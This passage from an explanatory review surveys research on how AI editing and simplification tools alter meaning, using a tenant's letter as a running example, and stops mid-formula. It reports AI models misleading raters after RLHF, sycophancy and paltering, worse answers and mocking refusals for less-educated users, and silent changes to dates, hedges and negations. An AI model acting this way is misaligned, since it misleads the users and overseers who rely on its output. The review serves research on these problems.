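One of these is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Let P be the word frequencies in the draft, Q those in the revision, and M the average of the two. Then

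JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all words, of P × log₂(P/M). The result is 0 if the two texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The students' revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3. Under the general instruction, Claude Haiku's averaged 0.476, the lowest of the three models, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

Those differences in vocabulary are large, but they are a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. "The tenant owes the landlord" and "The landlord owes the tenant" have a divergence of 0 because they contain the same words. If an assistant changes "before" to "on" once in a 200-word letter, the divergence is only about 0.005, but the letter now gives the landlord the wrong day. If it replaces half the words with perfect synonyms, the divergence is about 0.5, though the meaning stays the same.

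The other main measure is *embedding shift*. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content usually get similar lists. Abdulhai and colleagues computed these lists for each essay before and after revision and plotted them in two dimensions, using a method that keeps the directions in which the essays differ most. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The AI models' revisions moved essays further, all in much the same direction, to a region where no human essay lay. The pattern held with other embedding models.

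The researchers interpret that common direction partly as a shift towards supporting self-driving cars. It could also be a shift towards formal prose, since embeddings reflect tone and vocabulary as well as content, and the models cut pronouns and added nouns in every essay. Comparing essays for and against self-driving cars could help distinguish the two explanations. A shift towards support should move the essays against further than those in favour, whereas a change of tone should move both about equally.

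The study's better evidence on meaning comes from a separate experiment on the opinions people expressed. A hundred native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an OpenAI model. A language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among people who had the model generate much of their text than among those who wrote alone. Essays by people who used it only for information or advice resembled the unaided ones. The experiment therefore shows an effect among people who let the model do the writing, but the tenant wants an edit. For edits, the main evidence of reversed claims is examples like the one about perks and cons, which show that reversals happen but not how often.

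More reassuringly, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that the models they tested kept the core content of the texts they edited. Their study, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish or rewrite texts from seven collections, including Reddit stories, news articles and research abstracts. They compared embeddings of the texts before and after, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1.

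Rewriting also made the texts more alike in style. The researchers scored the complexity of the writing in each text, and rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21–50% wherever the reduction was statistically significant. Even an instruction about syntax and grammar usually had this effect. For instance, the variance fell by a quarter when GPT-3.5 applied it to the Reddit stories. The rewritten texts also revealed less about their authors. Software trained to guess traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from the original texts did worse on the rewritten ones, and its wrong guesses leaned towards older and more liberal authors.

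The two studies disagree less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Both find that models make different people's writing more alike. Both also rely heavily on embeddings to measure changes in meaning, but neither settles the question that way. A similarity score of 0.95 is hard to interpret without scores for texts whose meaning someone changed on purpose. For example, a 500-word letter that has lost one "not" would probably score very close to 1 against the original.

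Direct evidence shows that such general measures miss a lot. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses separate scoring programs for 52 types of document, each of which checks the details that matter for that type. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. General similarity measures, including one that used GPT 5.4 as the judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these scores. Sourati's result therefore suggests that rewritten texts usually stay on the same subject and make broadly the same points. It doesn't establish that they keep every date, amount and condition, and the tenant's letter depends on those details.

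### A pull towards one side

An edit can also keep the facts but change how strongly the writer seems to hold an opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) opens with an illustration in which a user drafts a post saying that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, and the improved version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI". Both versions are in favour, but the user's draft is only mildly so.

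To measure this, the researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They defined the bias of an edit as the score after editing minus the score before. An edit that moves a post from 0.6 to 0.7 has a bias of +0.1. The scores came from five classifiers per topic, which compared each text with human posts already labelled as for or against.

They tested nine models from five families, eight with publicly available weights plus OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The models had to improve existing posts or draft new ones from an argument, with explicit instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Each set of human posts contained equal numbers for and against, as far as the data allowed. The main analysis left out any edited post that had switched sides, on the grounds that a user would notice that and not publish it. (For users who have trouble reading the output,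 this assumption may be too generous.)

All the models introduced a bias on at least some topics. The researchers give the most detail on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. When it improved posts, it shifted the opinions in them on every topic, towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. Other models behaved similarly, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant bias. From the results across both tasks and 13 topics, the researchers single out nudges in favour of gun control and against atheism as examples.

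This design comes closer to measuring meaning than the word counts do. If editing only made posts more forceful, those in favour would move up, those against would move down, and the two would roughly cancel out. Style could still affect the result, though. If posts against feminism tend to be ruder than posts in favour, the classifiers would rate them as more favourable after polishing, even if their claims stayed the same. When the researchers instructed a model to take a conservative outlook, its bias in favour of abortion weakened or reversed. This confirms that the measure responds to opinion, but does not rule out that it also responds to other things.

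Political leaning alone cannot explain why a model would shift posts in favour of both Clinton and Trump. Part of the bias may be a preference for sounding positive, which would fit Abdulhai's finding that models added 37–54% more positive language to the essays. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for their opinions directly and found that their answers correlated only moderately with the bias in their edits (r = 0.41). For example, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked but edited posts against it.

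If AI edits partly shift text towards positive language, they may weaken complaints, though none of these studies covered complaints to landlords. An assistant could change "You have ignored me for two months" to "I would appreciate an update on my earlier messages", which sounds more professional but no longer accuses the landlord of anything.

### Lost hedges and negations

A *hedge* such as "perhaps", "some" or "in this study" limits a claim, and removing it makes the writer sound more certain than she was. Hedges also make prose wordier, so an assistant asked for clear or confident writing may cut them, even though the sentence is grammatical with or without them.

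The best count of how often meaning changes comes from summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the research supported, such as a finding about the patients in one trial restated as a finding about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, and most of the models overgeneralized even when told to be accurate.

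Human summarisers overgeneralise too, but less. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those by people. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is not quite the same. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, the odds ratio would imply that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is not quite three times the rate. The models are from 2025 or earlier. A patient may read "this drug works" in a plain summary when the finding was that the drug helped some people.

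A lost negation does more damage, because it reverses the claim. It may also be a particular danger for writers with dyslexia, who sometimes misspell the negation. One of the planted errors in Price and Wu's study turned "just not sustainable" into "just knot sustainable". A good assistant will restore the "not", but one that deletes "knot" as a stray word will return a fluent sentence in favour of what the writer was criticising. A model can also keep the "not" and still reverse the claim by swapping the things on either side of it, as the student's essay on self-driving cars shows.

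### Plain-language versions

In the cases so far, the user has mostly supplied the text. In reading tasks, the assistant often has to simplify text that someone else wrote, and it can mislead the user by saying something false or by leaving out something that matters.

Simplifying a single phrase can change its meaning. In *The Accessibility Illusion* (2025), Thakur describes asking GPT-4 to simplify ten comments by academic reviewers in finance, once in plain language and once for readers with cognitive disabilities. GPT-4 changed "endogeneity" to "hidden effects". Endogeneity covers cases where some factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, as when family background influences both education and income. A researcher told to look for "hidden effects" might search for missing data and overlook an obvious factor. "Bounded rationality", which means deciding with limited time and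 information, became "limited thinking ability". Ten comments are too few to estimate how often such changes occur, and no readers with disabilities took part.

One reader replied to Thakur that losing detail is the point of simplifying. A long story about a phone battery, a silent alarm and a missed train can fairly be shortened to "I overslept and missed the train". The objection is reasonable, so counting omissions is not enough. Someone has to judge whether the missing detail would have changed what the reader did. For example, the tenant needs the landlord's sentence about the late fee but can do without the paragraph about the building's history.

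*Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* counts errors in simplified medical scan reports that could have harmed the patient. Such errors appeared in 10% of the reports simplified by Mixtral-8x22B, 8.3% of those by Llama-3-70b, and none of those by GPT-4o. The first two are open models that a hospital can run on its own computers, which keeps patients' data private. The researchers warn about errors such as playing down a finding, for example by calling a tumour "small", and omitting information that matters for treatment.

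GPT-4o's clean record fits other evidence that the better models make few false statements when given the source. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports on a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. The most fluent systems were generally also rated highly factual. Older rule-based systems typically produced bad grammar but kept the facts intact, while early neural systems produced smooth text with wrong facts. The report adds that the remaining errors may be more insidious if users learn to trust systems that are mostly accurate.

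Omissions seem to be a more persistent problem than invented content, although the clearest counts come from medical records rather than plain-language versions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares ward-round records that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and physicians wrote for poisoning patients. GPT-5.1 invented information about as often as the physicians did (0.24 times per record against 0.28) but left information out about twice as often (1.45 against 0.68). Omissions made up about four fifths of its extra errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger evaluation, of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, where the omission rate was 3.45% and the rate of unsupported statements was 1.47%.

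Common ways of testing plain-language summaries can miss omissions entirely. *ReLay* (2026), a study of personalised medical summaries, uses one such method. A language model splits each summary into single claims and sets aside those that add background. Another model compares each remaining claim with the source and gives it 1 point if the source fully supports it, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not. The summary's faithfulness is the average:

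faithfulness = total points ÷ number of claims checked

The method works well for detecting false statements. In a sample of 77 claims, the model agreed with the majority of three medical annotators 90.9% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. But the formula averages only over claims in the summary. Suppose the landlord's letter says that rent is due on the first, that an engineer will come on Tuesday, and that a late fee applies after five days. A summary that leaves out only the fee scores a perfect 1. To catch the omission, a tester has to list what the reader needs to know from the source and look for each item in the summary.

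### Repeated edits

People seldom stop at one edit. They ask for a correction, then a shorter version, then a more polite one, and each request starts from the previous output. In this invented sequence, no single step looks serious:

1. "I cannot pay before Friday, when I get my wages."
2. "I will be able to pay on Friday, when I receive my wages."
3. "I will pay on Friday, when I receive my wages."
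4. "I will pay the outstanding rent in full on Friday."

In the first version, the tenant explained why she could not pay sooner. By the last, she was promising the full amount on a fixed day. Someone who compared each version only with the one before it might accept every change.

A formula from Tsirtsis and colleagues shows how a steady pull accumulates. They use it to study how opinions spread through a social network in which an AI system edits what people say, but it applies equally well to one text that goes through the same edit several times. Let x be the opinion in the draft and ν the point towards which the model pulls. A single edit produces

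f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where m is between 0 and 1, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. After n edits, the remaining distance from ν is mⁿ times the original distance. If each edit keeps 90% of the distance, then seven edits remove more than half of it, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Real edits are less regular than this, and a user who objects along the way will interrupt the process.

Laban and colleagues directly measured how damage accumulates over repeated edits, using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built on their 52 types of document. To detect damage without having a person check every output, they adapted *backtranslation*, the practice of translating a translation back into its original language to compare it with the original text. Each task in the benchmark can be reversed. For instance, a model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back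 into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers ran ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with 19 models.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious failure by edit 2 | Runs with a serious failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
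| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 77.2% | 96.4% |

The score measures how similar the document is to the original, and a serious failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. Over 20 edits, the three best models lost about 25% on average, and all 19 models lost an average of 50%. The researchers also gave four OpenAI models basic tools for editing files and running code. These models lost a further six points on average, although a better-designed system might do better.

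About 80% of the damage came from serious failures rather than a gradual buildup of small errors, and between these failures the models often returned documents almost intact. A user who carefully checks the first few edits and finds nothing wrong therefore learns little about the next one. The type of damage also depended on the model, with weaker ones mostly deleting content and the best ones mostly keeping it but making it inaccurate. This may not be an improvement for someone who reads with difficulty, because a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing paragraph, which makes a letter visibly shorter.

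These tasks are harder than anything the tenant is likely to ask for. The documents were several thousand words long, with other files alongside as distractions, and many tasks involved reorganising the whole document. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000, and a one-page letter is shorter than either. Models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, as tested, are only 16 months apart. The best models in the table date from early 2026, so their successors probably lose less.

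## Why training on user approval can hide errors

Assistants learn some of their editing habits from human ratings. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what those people liked. If the raters overlook an error, training on their ratings does not discourage it.

### How ratings become behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works roughly like this:

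1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict such choices. It gives every answer a score, called a reward.
3. They adjust the first model so that it produces high-reward answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the ideal result of the third step. If a model gave answer y with probability π₀(y) before training, and r(y) is the reward for that answer, the new probability is proportional to

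π₀(y) × e^(β·r(y))

where β stands for how hard the developers push for reward. This makes a fault more common if answers that contain it tend to earn higher rewards. It can't introduce a fault that the model never had, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves zero.

### A small model of approval

The figures here are invented for illustration. An assistant polishes a letter, and the better prose is worth g to the user. With probability p, the edit also introduces an error that costs her L. A rater notices such an error with probability d and, on noticing it, marks the edit down by its full cost. On average,

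approval = g − d·p·L

true benefit = g − p·L

With g = 2, p = 0.05 and L = 100, the true benefit is −3, so the user would be better off without the edit. A rater who catches a fifth of the errors (d = 0.2) scores the edit +1, while one who catches four fifths (d = 0.8) scores it −2.

Since raters usually compare answers, it helps to add a minimal edit that improves the prose less and rarely goes wrong.

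| | Fluency edit | Minimal edit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of better prose (g) | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of an error (p) | 5% | 0.5% |
| True benefit | −3 | +0.5 |
| Approval when d = 0.2 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Approval when d = 0.8 | −2 | +0.6 |

The weaker rater slightly prefers the fluency edit, and training can turn this preference into a strong habit. Suppose the assistant starts by making each kind of edit half the time, and the reward for each equals the weaker rater's average approval. By the formula above, the share of fluency edits rises to 52% when β = 1 and to 95% when β = 30.

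The model also suggests that training on approval rewards making errors harder to notice as much as it rewards reducing them, even if nobody intends to deceive. Approval depends on d and p only through their product, so halving the number of errors has the same effect on it as halving the share that raters notice. Either change raises the weaker rater's score from +1 to +1.5. Halving the errors also raises the true benefit from −3 to −0.5, while making them harder to notice leaves it at −3.

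Real raters sometimes object to correct changes, a possibility the model leaves out. They may also notice an error without realising its consequences. A rater who sees that "before Friday" has become "on Friday" might consider the change trivial.

### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes errors harder to notice. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, and these raters could read the passage. The raters were native English speakers with experience of such tasks, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 instead of $1.50 when their verdict was correct. In a second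 experiment, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model based on public chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
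| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were correct hardly more often after RLHF than before. In the approval model, d fell from 0.59 to about 0.35 in the first row. The raters put in at least as much time as before, using the full three minutes on the questions in both cases and spending slightly longer on the programs after RLHF. The trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters thought to write.

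Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model, usually too little to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, describes a rerun of the question-answering experiment that used the public chatbot ratings. The rerun gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy then rose along with the reward.

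Their rerun also has gaps. When they removed the full passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning may therefore explain part of the difference. They also did not repeat the study with human raters or correct the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The original researchers replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source.

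The criticism seems right about ordinary RLHF, and the effect size in the table is probably a poor guide to the effect there. But a reward model that never sees the passage is much like a tenant rating a translation of a letter she can't read. The comparison is weaker for the assistant, because Llama 2 usually lacked the text it needed and could do little except guess and argue, while an assistant editing a letter has the whole draft.

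*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Faults that come before the ratings

Most sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, may arise before a model is trained on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models for sycophancy after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any training on preferences, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

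This is compatible with the formula from Shapira and colleagues, in which training amplifies existing faults, but it suggests that the amplification can be small. A developer who fixed only the ratings might therefore leave most of the problem in place.

Sycophancy is also easier to see than a changed date, so the result may not carry over to hidden errors. The approval model can also apply to example answers, because somebody has to choose or filter them. A person who misses the wrong date in a polished letter may include that letter as an example of good work.

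### Worse answers for users with little schooling

The approval model treats errors as equally likely for every user. The problem would be worse if assistants made more errors for the users least able to notice them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported a similar pattern, which they called *sandbagging*. They put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions about common misconceptions, and models gave more wrong answers to the "very uneducated" users. The models were not publicly available, and the researchers did not report how the models performed without a biography.

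Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, extended the test to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They first released the study in 2024, and all three models are now old. They used 817 questions about misconceptions and 1,000 school science questions. For one comparison, they wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education. These are the shares of science questions that each model answered correctly:

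| User described in the biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, little education | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, little education | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Only Claude shows the expected pattern clearly. Llama did worse with any biography, and among the American users it did worst for the educated user. GPT-4's scores barely changed here, although with another set of biographies it scored two to three points lower on science questions for users with little education. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography suggested poor English or little schooling.

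Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused less educated Americans no more often than anyone else. About 44% of its responses to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, presumably as a share of refusals, since the researchers annotated those. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote one refusal in which Claude said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Refusals count as incorrect answers, so they explain part of the fall in accuracy, but the user can at least see a refusal and ask someone else.

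Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff failed to reproduce sandbagging in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). They gave 750 reasoning problems to six models, including Claude 3 Opus, and found no significant difference between educated and uneducated users. This was not a close repeat of the 2022 test, because the problems did not have popular misconceptions as tempting wrong answers. There were also only 150 problems of each type, so Claude's loss of about four points for the less educated American would amount to six problems, which the test could easily miss.

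### Newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated Poole-Dayan's test on the leading models of 2026. *Who's Asking?* (2025) has the closest design, but the Claude models it tested, though slightly newer, are also outdated. Users described as having a basic reading level got less accurate answers than those described as advanced readers, particularly from the two Sonnet models. The patronising tone, however, had largely gone by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

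Newer studies mostly vary how the user writes, which still affects open models' answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open models on writing tasks such as editing and letters. They used a language model to translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of skill. Misspellings in the request did not carry over into the answers, but poor organisation and limited vocabulary did. Improving one aspect of the request's English by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

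Those effects are modest, and part of them may come from vague requests, which give any helper less to work with. The scoring was also done by another language model, which agreed only moderately with human judges. Still, this is the most relevant evidence for the tenant because it concerns help with writing.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 12 open models diagnosed the same cases less accurately when the facts were given in a patient's own way of speaking than when they were given in clinical language. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the researchers did not detect a smaller gap among them.

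Other results point to smaller or different effects. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used real conversation histories instead of written biographies. Differences between groups of users in the answers to high-stakes questions were statistically significant but small, and arose mainly because the groups had talked about different topics. The models were poor at guessing who the user was.

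*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Telling the models that the user was Black increased refusals, while instructions written in African American or Singaporean English reduced them almost to zero. The study examined race and nationality rather than schooling, but its result is a reason not to assume that models respond to a user's way of writing as they would to a stated background.

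The risk may grow as assistants remember more about their users. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), small language models played users learning facts from a larger model. These simulated users were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model drew on a personal history. No people took part, so the study shows only that personal details can interfere with factual answers.

### Possible causes

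Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters with less expertise reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that models learn to give such answers to less educated users. This explanation is plausible under the approval model, but it also assumes that raters favour worse answers specifically in conversations that look like those of less educated users. That could happen if users rate their own conversations, but it is less likely if the same paid annotators rate everybody's.

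The researchers also mention biased training text, which explains the mockery better. Some of Claude's refusals imitated broken English or rural speech, much like caricatures in fiction. Raters seem unlikely to have rewarded this. Claude's training text probably contained many such caricatures, and the model continued the biography in the same style. Caution could explain other refusals, since Claude sometimes wrote that it did not want to mislead the user. For Llama, the simplest explanation is that any biography interfered with its answers.

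A good test would use the same biographies on one model before and after training on ratings, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. None of these studies did that. The evidence that some models gave some users worse answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that training on ratings was the cause.

### Better ratings and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to show raters the source, since a rater who reads only the finished letter can't know that "on Friday" replaced "before Friday". But raters who have the source can still miss errors. Wen's raters had the passage and still accepted over 40% of the wrong answers before RLHF began, and most of the students in Tarragona who had both the English and Spanish earthquake instructions left *puerta* unchanged.

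Raters may also need to know about the user. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026), evaluators judged health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators who knew the user's circumstances rated the advice 3 out of 7 for safety, while those who did not rated the same advice 5. For the tenant's letter, it would help raters to know that her wages arrive on Friday. Collecting such facts would take up her time and reduce her privacy somewhat.

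Expert raters, or bilingual ones for translations, should catch more errors. In the approval model, a harmful edit wins approval whenever g is between d·p·L and p·L. With the figures above, that range is 1 to 5 for the weaker rater and 4 to 5 for the stronger one, so expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead of for a proxy of human approval, the remaining errors misled people far less often. But they had reliable answers to train on, which for the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit. Rating millions of letters that way would be expensive.

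Developers can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. Software can detect agreement fairly easily. A similar penalty for meaning drift would need software that detects the drift, and it would not apply to any drift the software missed.

Raters could instead give feedback after they know the consequences. The tenant might approve the letter at first and change her mind when her landlord complains. But real consequences arrive late, and she may never connect them to the edit. She might also still approve of a harmful change if the landlord happens not to mind it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight, which avoids the wait. For her letter, the simulation would have to include what she meant, or the simulated landlord would have no reason to find anything wrong.

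All these remedies improve the judgement of whoever does the rating. Developers could also train assistants to write so that weaker readers can check the output themselves. Suppose the user repairs every error she notices, at no cost. Only the errors she misses then hurt her, and her benefit becomes

g − (1 − d)·p·L

With the earlier figures, this is −2 for a user who catches a fifth of the errors and +1 for one who catches four fifths. The edit leaves the weaker reader worse off, even though she would rate it at +1. An expert's rating would not reflect this difference unless the developers asked for it, because the expert can easily read both versions of the letter.

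To train an assistant to write output that is easy to check, developers could plant errors in different versions of an output and reward the versions in which weaker readers find more of them. They would have to reward accuracy separately, since a text can be easy to check and still wrong. They would also have to account for reading time, and penalise omissions so that the assistant does not simply leave out whatever is hard to check. The method can do much less when the assistant reads a document for the user, who cannot see what a summary has left out.

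## Deciding which changes to make, flag or ask about

Whatever its training, an assistant that edits a letter has to decide what to do about each change it could make. It has four options:

1. Leave the text alone.
2. Make the change silently.
3. Make the change and add a *flag*, which is a notice that points the user to a particular change or doubt in the output.
4. Ask the user first.

No single option suits every change. If the assistant left everything alone, the tenant would send a letter full of spelling mistakes. If it flagged all thirty corrections, she would have thirty notices to read as well as the letter.

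### What a change touches

Researchers have distinguished surface edits from changes of meaning since the early 1980s, according to *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026). In a common version, fixing grammar, spelling or formatting is a surface edit, while adding information, correcting facts or simplifying is a change of meaning. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which concerns hospital summaries drafted by a language model, also counts changes in how specific or confident a statement is as changes of content, such as replacing "recent headache" with "headache since 5 days ago".

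Many of these schemes classify edits by the editor's intention, so they can miss unintended changes in meaning. An assistant that replaced "before Friday" with "on Friday" to fix the preposition would class the edit as grammar, even though it changes the meaning.

People also disagree about whether an edit has changed the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers compared claims with rewritten versions, with the changed words highlighted. The most lenient saw a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and the strictest in 32.7%. People can agree much more easily on whether an edit touched a date or the word "not", and ordinary software can find many such edits by comparing the two texts. The last column of this table is a suggested starting point, based on the rule in the next part.

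| What the change touches | Invented example | Risk | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "recieve" to "receive" | Low, unless the misspelling could stand for two words | Change silently |
| Word choice | "cold" to "chilly" | Usually low, but little to gain | Leave alone |
| Names, numbers and dates | "£650" to "£560" | High, and the result looks normal | Leave alone, or ask if the draft contradicts itself |
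| Negation, hedges and commitments | "I may move out" to "I will move out" | High | Leave alone or ask |
| Tone | "You ignored me" to "I may have missed your reply" | Depends on what the user wants | Leave alone unless she asked |
| Added or deleted claims | Adding "I have always paid on time" | High | Leave out additions and keep what she wrote |

Changes to hedges and commitments are common enough to deserve their own row. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. When asked only to polish, the models softened 3–11% of the claims. Under most prompts that mentioned peer review, they softened 14–33%. The three models tested with a request for scientific accuracy, and no mention of reviewers, also added doubts that the paragraph did not support. A tenant who adds "make sure it's all correct" might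 therefore get back a more hesitant letter.

In other tasks the shift goes the other way. Most of the models tested in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tended to make scientific and medical statements more certain when rephrasing them. An assistant therefore can't correct for the problem by always leaning towards caution.

### An illustrative rule

The choice between these options can be written as a comparison of expected costs. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it uses five quantities:

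- p is the chance that the change alters the meaning.
- H is the harm if an altered meaning reaches the reader.
- q is the chance that this user resolves a flag correctly.
- c is the attention that a flag takes.
- E is the cost of leaving the original error in place.

Suppose p = 0.02, H = 100, c = 1 and E = 1.5.

| Option | Expected cost | User with q = 0.8 | User with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
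| Leave the text alone | E | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Change silently | pH | 2 | 2 |
| Change and flag | p(1 − q)H + c | **1.4** | 2.6 |

Flagging has the lowest expected loss of the three options for the user who resolves four flags in five. It has the highest for the user who resolves one in five, and the assistant should leave her wording alone. Compared with a silent change, a flag reduces the expected loss by pqH but adds c, so with these numbers it is better only if q is above 0.5. It is better than leaving the text alone only if q is above 0.75. Flags therefore help least the users who cannot act on them, who are also the most likely to miss the error without one.

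Reading speed also affects the choice. If a slow reader resolves flags just as well (q = 0.8) but the effort per flag, c, is 1.2 instead of 1, the expected loss from flagging is 1.6, and leaving the text alone becomes the better option. Developers could measure c instead of guessing it. *Time Is Effort* (2025), for example, estimates how long people spend fixing the output of grammar tools from the number and type of edits.

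The rule does not account for users who respond to a flag by undoing a sound correction. If the careful reader does this one time in ten, her expected loss from flagging is about 1.55, slightly more than from leaving the text alone. The table therefore favors flagging only slightly, even for her.

A more serious objection is that when the original error is harmful (E = 5), the rule selects a silent change for the weaker reader, which hides a risky change from the person least able to find it. She might reasonably want to know about the change even if she can't judge it, and a notice she can't use could still help a neighbour who reads the letter for her. The rule counts neither benefit. In such cases, the assistant should look for a notice she can use, or ask her a question.

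### Asking first

The idea that software should weigh the disruption of interrupting someone is older than language models. Microsoft's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a late-1990s project led by Eric Horvitz that inferred what a user wanted and decided when to open a dialogue.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. For each possible question, the model estimates how well it would do after each possible answer and averages these estimates. It then subtracts how well it would do by acting now, and a penalty for asking. The model asks the question with the highest score, if that score is positive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) likewise has the assistant ask only when asking is worth more than acting at once.

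The user may also answer wrongly, which matters for people who misread questions. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, includes this possibility by giving each question a fixed cost and each answer a chance of being wrong. If a wrong answer has probability e and asking costs k, an assistant that follows the answer has an expected cost of

eH + k

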